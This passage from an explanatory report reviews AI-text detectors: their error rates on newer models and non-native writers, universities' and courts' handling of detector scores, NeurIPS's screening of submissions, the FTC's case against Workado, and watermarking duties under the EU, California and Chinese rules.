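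An institution might try to keep up with new models by collecting text from each one. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated two ways of doing this. They also tested Pangram, a detector that a leading AI conference used in 2026 to reject papers. The table shows how all three performed on human-written abstracts and on rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest model.

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
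|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, one for each version; any one can flag a text | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram | 0.02% | 79.8% |

With 23 detectors, the false positives add up because each detector wrongly flags a partly different set of human-written abstracts. The single detector avoids this problem but misses a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it was trained on examples of them.

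Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, the strongest evidence so far for a low false-positive rate in any detector. Its miss rate varied widely between models. Out of 400 rewrites by each model version, it missed 26 by GPT-5 (6.5 percent) and 319 by Muse-Glimmer (80 percent). Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant link between a model's release date and Pangram's miss rate. Pangram also missed more of the rewrites in the health sciences (45 percent) than in the social sciences (27 percent).

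Epoch AI used the same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, which missed none of its 297 plainly prompted texts. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Epoch AI's models wrote from scratch, while Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrote human abstracts and kept their content. As with the polished abstracts, some universities might allow such a rewrite. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, soon after the test, and its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer.

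Nakajima and Mizuno also tried four older open detectors, including OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. With its threshold set to flag 1 percent of human abstracts, the GPT-2 detector caught a median of 0.1 percent of the rewrites. Its good results in 2023 don't show how well it detects text from current models.

### Non-native writers

The best-known figure on non-native writers comes from another 2023 study, by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) recounts how Liang's team ran seven detectors on 91 essays Chinese students had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of them, compared with 5 percent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Liang's team attributed the gap to perplexity, since people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words. HEPI's *Catching the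 wrong students* (2026), a commentary on British universities, still cites the 61 percent figure as evidence about detectors.

That figure is now too high for at least one tool. Al Ali and colleagues ran the same essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector, which flagged 23 percent of the Chinese students' essays and none of the American ones. The best of Liang's seven detectors had flagged 48 percent of the Chinese students' essays. A gap of 23 percentage points is still serious. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, does not seem to explain it, because Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to the essays' perplexity.

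In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias. They compared 450 essays by learners of Czech with 450 by Czech schoolchildren, and the learners' writing was less predictable, meaning it had higher perplexity. Learners use simpler words, which lowers perplexity, but they also make grammatical mistakes, which raise it, and Czech has many more word endings to get wrong than English. In samples of 100 essays from each group, Plagramme flagged 2 percent of the learners' essays and 1 percent of the schoolchildren's.

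Results for English depend heavily on the detector. Park and colleagues obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each before and after professional editing, from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Thirteen open detectors had false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent on the manuscripts from before ChatGPT. Editing by a native speaker lowered the rate for one detector, MAGE, from 17 to 8 percent, but raised it for another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25 to 32 percent. Since the author and content stayed the same, the change must come from the wording. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native writers, so they could not determine whether the detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often. They also tested no commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero and found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants or among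 those who had taken an English test.

Park and colleagues cite the 2023 study by Weber-Wulff's team as further evidence that detectors misjudge non-native writing, but that study tested machine-translated texts. The Czech results help explain why this is a separate problem. A translation program removes a learner's mistakes and uses common, predictable wording, so a translated text may look more like AI writing than the same person's own English would. That would fit the extra false positives on translated texts in 2023, and the cause would then be the program's wording, whatever the writer's background. GPTZero, which produced the most of these false positives, has since done much better on ordinary human writing, but the later tests did not examine translated texts.

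## What universities, publishers and regulators have done with detectors

Weber-Wulff and colleagues accept in their discussion that a detector's report can give a teacher "a hint" of misconduct, as long as the teacher then talks to the student and does not rely on the report alone. But they write in their conclusion that the tools they tested "should not be used in academic settings", which would rule out even that use.

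Their main argument is that an accused student has no evidence to rebut. They also think that without such evidence a university will rarely be able to prove this kind of misconduct, even when it happened. This is a good argument against using scores as proof, but a weaker one against using them as hints. To rule out hints as well, the researchers would have to show that teachers don't treat the scores as hints. They have no data on this, only their own experience and private conversations, which suggest that many academics believe what the tools report.

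Weber-Wulff et al. (2023) recommend that written assessment focus more on how students develop their skills and less on the finished text, instead of relying on detection. A teacher might, for example, mark an outline and a draft before the final essay. The study did not test whether this prevents cheating, and marking the extra work takes more of a teacher's time than running a detector.

### University decisions

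Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, four months after its launch. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), staff calculated that, at the 1 percent false-positive rate Turnitin claimed, the detector would have wrongly labelled about 750 of them as AI-written. The calculation applies that rate to every paper, which is fair because ChatGPT did not exist for most of 2022. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had said only that its detector looks for patterns common in AI writing.

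Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the company's plagiarism checker. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo to instructors from the vice provost, Davis (2026) calculated that a 1 percent false positive rate would have produced about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assessments the university ran through the detector in autumn 2024. The true number at that rate would be somewhat lower, because AI probably wrote some of the assessments.

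The memo's figures on misconduct hearings are better evidence of harm. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the hearings on AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the case rested only on a detector's result. The students in those cases may not all have been innocent, but the figures show that instructors kept bringing cases on a score alone, as Weber-Wulff and colleagues had feared.

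Some teachers at Washington State objected to the cancellation. A post to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* complained that it came mid-semester without warning, and that teachers of online and writing-heavy courses needed more help with widespread unauthorised AI use. Davis's memo offers little to replace the detector in the short term. It recommends redesigning assessments and warns that even experts at spotting AI writing wrongly flag 4 percent or more of human texts, so a teacher's suspicion is not enough for a finding either.

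The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025 and cited Weber-Wulff et al. among its reasons. The study is weak support for that decision, because Turnitin flagged none of the 18 human texts in it. Waterloo's own testing is more relevant. According to the university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), the detector labelled human writing as 100 percent AI-generated more than once. The university did not publish the number of texts it tested, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. It also mentioned the cost. Local News Matters (2025) found that the California State University system had paid an extra $163,000 for the detector that year.

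Other universities still use detectors but restrict how teachers can use the scores. Austin Peay State University in Tennessee directs teachers who want a detector to Turnitin, with which it has a contract. Under the guidance in its *Generative AI Resources*, a score is one part of a teacher-led review that includes a direct conversation with the student.

The University of Melbourne told the student magazine Farrago that it requires staff to consider evidence beyond a detector score before they report misconduct. The student union's advocacy service recalled many allegations based only on Turnitin scores in the months after Turnitin's detector launched in 2023. The service said staff training and policy reforms in 2025 had improved matters, but it still considers the detector too unreliable to be the sole basis for a concern.

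A more general objection to acting on a score is that its meaning depends on how many students use AI, which a university does not know. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* gives an example from Bassett and colleagues (2026), in which a detector catches 90 percent of AI papers and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. If p is the share of papers that AI wrote, the chance that a flagged paper is by AI is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p)), which can be below 50 percent or above 95 percent, depending on p.

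The formula is right, but the lower figure assumes an unlikely level of AI use. The chance that a flagged paper was written by AI falls below 50 percent only if AI wrote fewer than about 1.1 percent of all the papers. If AI wrote 10 percent of them, the chance is 91 percent, and at 18 percent it passes 95. If AI use is as common as recent evidence suggests, the bigger problem is uncertainty about the false-positive rate on a university's own students. Even if 95 percent of flags were correct, a university that suspended students on flags alone would still punish some innocent ones.

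### Rulings on detector scores

The New York court case *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), decided by Judge Randy Sue Marber, began with a detector score. A first-year student with autism submitted a history essay to Adelphi University in November 2024. The professor ran it through Turnitin, which gave an AI score of 100 percent, and reported the student. The student denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors, one of them ZeroGPT, that rated the essay as human-written. Adelphi found the student responsible, required the student to attend a plagiarism workshop and refused an appeal.

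On 28 January 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear the student's record. Her main reason was an email in which the professor had advised the student to remind the integrity office that AI had not written the essay. In her view, this undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. Adelphi had also broken its own rules. It gave the student no opportunity to bring an adviser, ignored the two other detector results, and let the official who issued the finding also handle the appeal.

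Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or whether a university may use one. She faulted the university for not considering the other two detectors' results, so her decision treats such results as something an accused student can use in their defense. They may not be strong evidence of innocence, since detectors also miss AI writing.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, has also focused on procedure. In a case described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a student with autism received a mark of zero for an essay that a detector had flagged. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own. The OIA was satisfied that the university's panel had not relied on the detector alone. It upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the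 student's planning notes and had compared the essay with other work without sharing all of that evidence. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

Another complaint shows that talking to the student does not remove the risk. HEPI reports that a student whose first language was not English told a misconduct panel that they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

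According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, the OIA issued guidance in July 2025 telling universities to be mindful of detectors' "limitations" and of possible bias against international and disabled students, but did not forbid them to use detectors. The OIA describes the number of AI complaints it reviews as small, so these cases cannot show how often universities get such decisions wrong.

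### The case for screening

Turnitin says that teachers should use a score to start a conversation and should make the decision themselves. Austin Peay's rules are similar, and the University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* credits the company with explaining its tool's weaknesses at launch. But the hearings at Washington State and the synonyms case show that a vendor's advice does not determine how teachers and panels use a score.

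Jabarian and Imas propose a fixed cap on false positives, which would give universities more control. With a cap of 0.5 percent, Washington State could have expected no more than about 743 wrong flags in autumn 2024. The university could then have debated whether that number was acceptable before anyone accused a student.

A cap's main weakness is that someone has to test detectors against it on suitable texts. A threshold that meets the cap on news articles may not meet it on first-year essays, and later tests have little data on student writing. A cap also cannot settle whether students may use AI to polish their own drafts. Nakajima and Mizuno add that institutions should recheck a detector's accuracy whenever a new language model comes out.

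Academic publishing has gone further than universities in acting on detector scores. Nakajima and Mizuno note that the journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, used Pangram in 2026 to screen its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. On its default setting, Pangram classified 273 of the 969 submissions as AI-written throughout.

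To reduce the risk of false positives before rejecting anyone, the NeurIPS organisers had Pangram judge passages of about 100 words instead of its usual 250 to 350 (NeurIPS, 2026). A few AI sentences could lead it to flag a whole passage of the usual length. With the shorter passages, the share of papers with at least 90 percent of their passages flagged fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. The organisers combined each paper's share of flagged passages with other information about its authors.

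| Share of passages flagged | Additional condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none | rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | an author had another rejected paper, or several sole-author papers with at least one above this score | rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | none | asked for evidence | 123 |

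The 178 rejected papers made up 18.4 percent of submissions, and their authors could not normally appeal. The other 123 groups of authors had until 15 June to supply a version history showing what they had written before using AI and how they had checked the text afterwards.

Fully human papers cannot account for most of the rejections. As a check, the organisers ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, and it flagged less than half the passages in each. By the standard applied earlier to the 2023 results, this rules out a false-positive rate above about 2.3 percent, or 22 of the 969 submissions. Nakajima and Mizuno's much larger test of Pangram suggests the true number is far smaller.

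It is harder to know how many rejected authors had used AI only in ways the track allowed. The organisers asked GPT-5.5 to edit ten passages in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. But this test was small, and Pangram flagged most of the older abstracts that Gemini polished for Karr and colleagues, though Gemini had more freedom to rewrite. The organisers classed heavy copy-editing and translation as borderline, so some authors may have broken a rule whose limits were unclear.

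The organisers put the burden of proof on the authors, arguing that the research community should not have to take on the work of making finer distinctions. This is easier to defend at a conference than at a university, because a rejected paper can go to another venue, while a misconduct finding may stay on a student's record. The organisers' demand for a version history is similar to Weber-Wulff and colleagues' advice to look at how a text developed. A university could ask for such a history with every essay, which would avoid singling out the students whom a detector flags.

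### What became of the tested tools

Turnitin and GPTZero are still widely used, but some of the other tools soon became unavailable. OpenAI withdrew its classifier before the journal published the study. DetectGPT's website began returning only error messages after the first round of testing and was still doing so when the researchers submitted their paper.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against the company behind Content at Scale, the detector that came last in the study. According to the complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado was formerly known as Content at Scale AI. Workado had advertised that its detector could tell AI text from human text with 98.3 percent accuracy and that it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

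According to the complaint, Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying program. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. In the students' tests, it did much worse on other kinds of writing, which most of Workado's customers submitted. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text was 74.5 percent, and it caught 53.2 percent of the AI text.

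When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said the detector's accuracy on general content was "just 53 percent". That figure is the share of AI texts the detector caught. Its accuracy was 74.5 percent, which is still far below the advertised 98 percent, so the mistake does not weaken the case.

The commissioners voted 3–0 to approve the final order. According to the FTC, it forbids Workado from advertising the effectiveness of any detector without reliable evidence. The order does not restrict the use of detectors, and the complaint does not cite the 2023 study. The two sets of results may not concern the same program, because the researchers tested Content at Scale in March 2023, and in October Workado was advertising a figure of 98.3 percent as the result of an upgrade.

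Workado also offered to reword text so that detectors would not flag it. Weber-Wulff and colleagues had noticed that Writer similarly advised users to edit a text until it contained less "detectable AI content". Such companies' detectors are partly tools for people who want their AI writing to pass as human.

### Marking at source

Regulators have mostly chosen marking at source over detection. With this approach, the AI provider adds a mark when its system produces a text, so that someone can later check for it. The mark can be a visible notice, metadata in a file, or a watermark in the choice of words. An AI-text detector has no such mark to look for and must guess from the style.

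In one common kind of text watermark, the system uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before the model chooses each word, and the model slightly favours one half. A checker with the key counts how many words come from the favoured halves. In unmarked text, about 50 percent should. If 130 of 200 words (65 percent) do, the odds of this happening by chance are less than one in 50,000. With only 40 words, a share that high would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

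The provider can therefore calculate the false-positive rate from the watermark's design, at least approximately, without having to estimate it from a sample of human writing. The example also shows why watermarks work badly on short texts. Because the watermark is in the words, replacing enough of them removes it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as such. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. A separate duty requires labels on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, unless the text is under human review and editorial responsibility, so it would not normally apply to a student's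 essay.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out how providers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories must use both metadata and a watermark for most kinds of content. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only for texts longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The drafters accept that text watermarks may be less reliable than others, so they let providers restrict the checking tool to verified experts, including educational institutions.

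The code does not rely on detectors. It makes what it calls forensic detection optional for signatories, because such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. These methods try to recognise a provider's output after someone has removed the marks. The drafters' conclusion was similar to the one Weber-Wulff and colleagues had reached three years earlier, although the drafters were judging the technology against a legal standard for providers, not as evidence against students.

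California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio. They must also offer a free "AI detection tool" for these media, which detects the provider's own marks rather than AI-generated content in general. The act sets no requirements for text.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text. Providers must add metadata to files of AI-generated text, and a visible notice where the rules on text-generation services require one. Platforms that distribute content must check for the metadata. If a platform finds none and the user has not declared AI use, it must still label the content as suspected AI output when it detects other traces of generation. The rules leave more room for AI-text detectors than the European code does, though they do not prescribe one.

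The 2023 study tested no watermarks, so its error rates and ranking of tools do not apply to these laws. Its findings on altered text are still a warning, because rewording with Quillbot greatly reduced detection and would also replace many of the words that carry a watermark. The study cannot show how many texts would escape detection this way. The code forbids signatories to offer tools whose purpose is to defeat the marks, but this ban would probably not cover a general paraphrasing program.

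The study's objection that students cannot check a score applies only partly to results produced under the code. A user can download a digitally signed result that identifies the text and the checking tool, and the result must state whether it rests on a watermark or on forensic detection. Such a result would be easier to contest than a bare percentage. But if the provider gives only experts access, a student may still depend on the university to run the check.

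If a translation program adds a watermark to its output, a checker may correctly find the mark in an essay whose ideas and argument are entirely the student's own. The university would still have to decide whether its rules allow machine translation.
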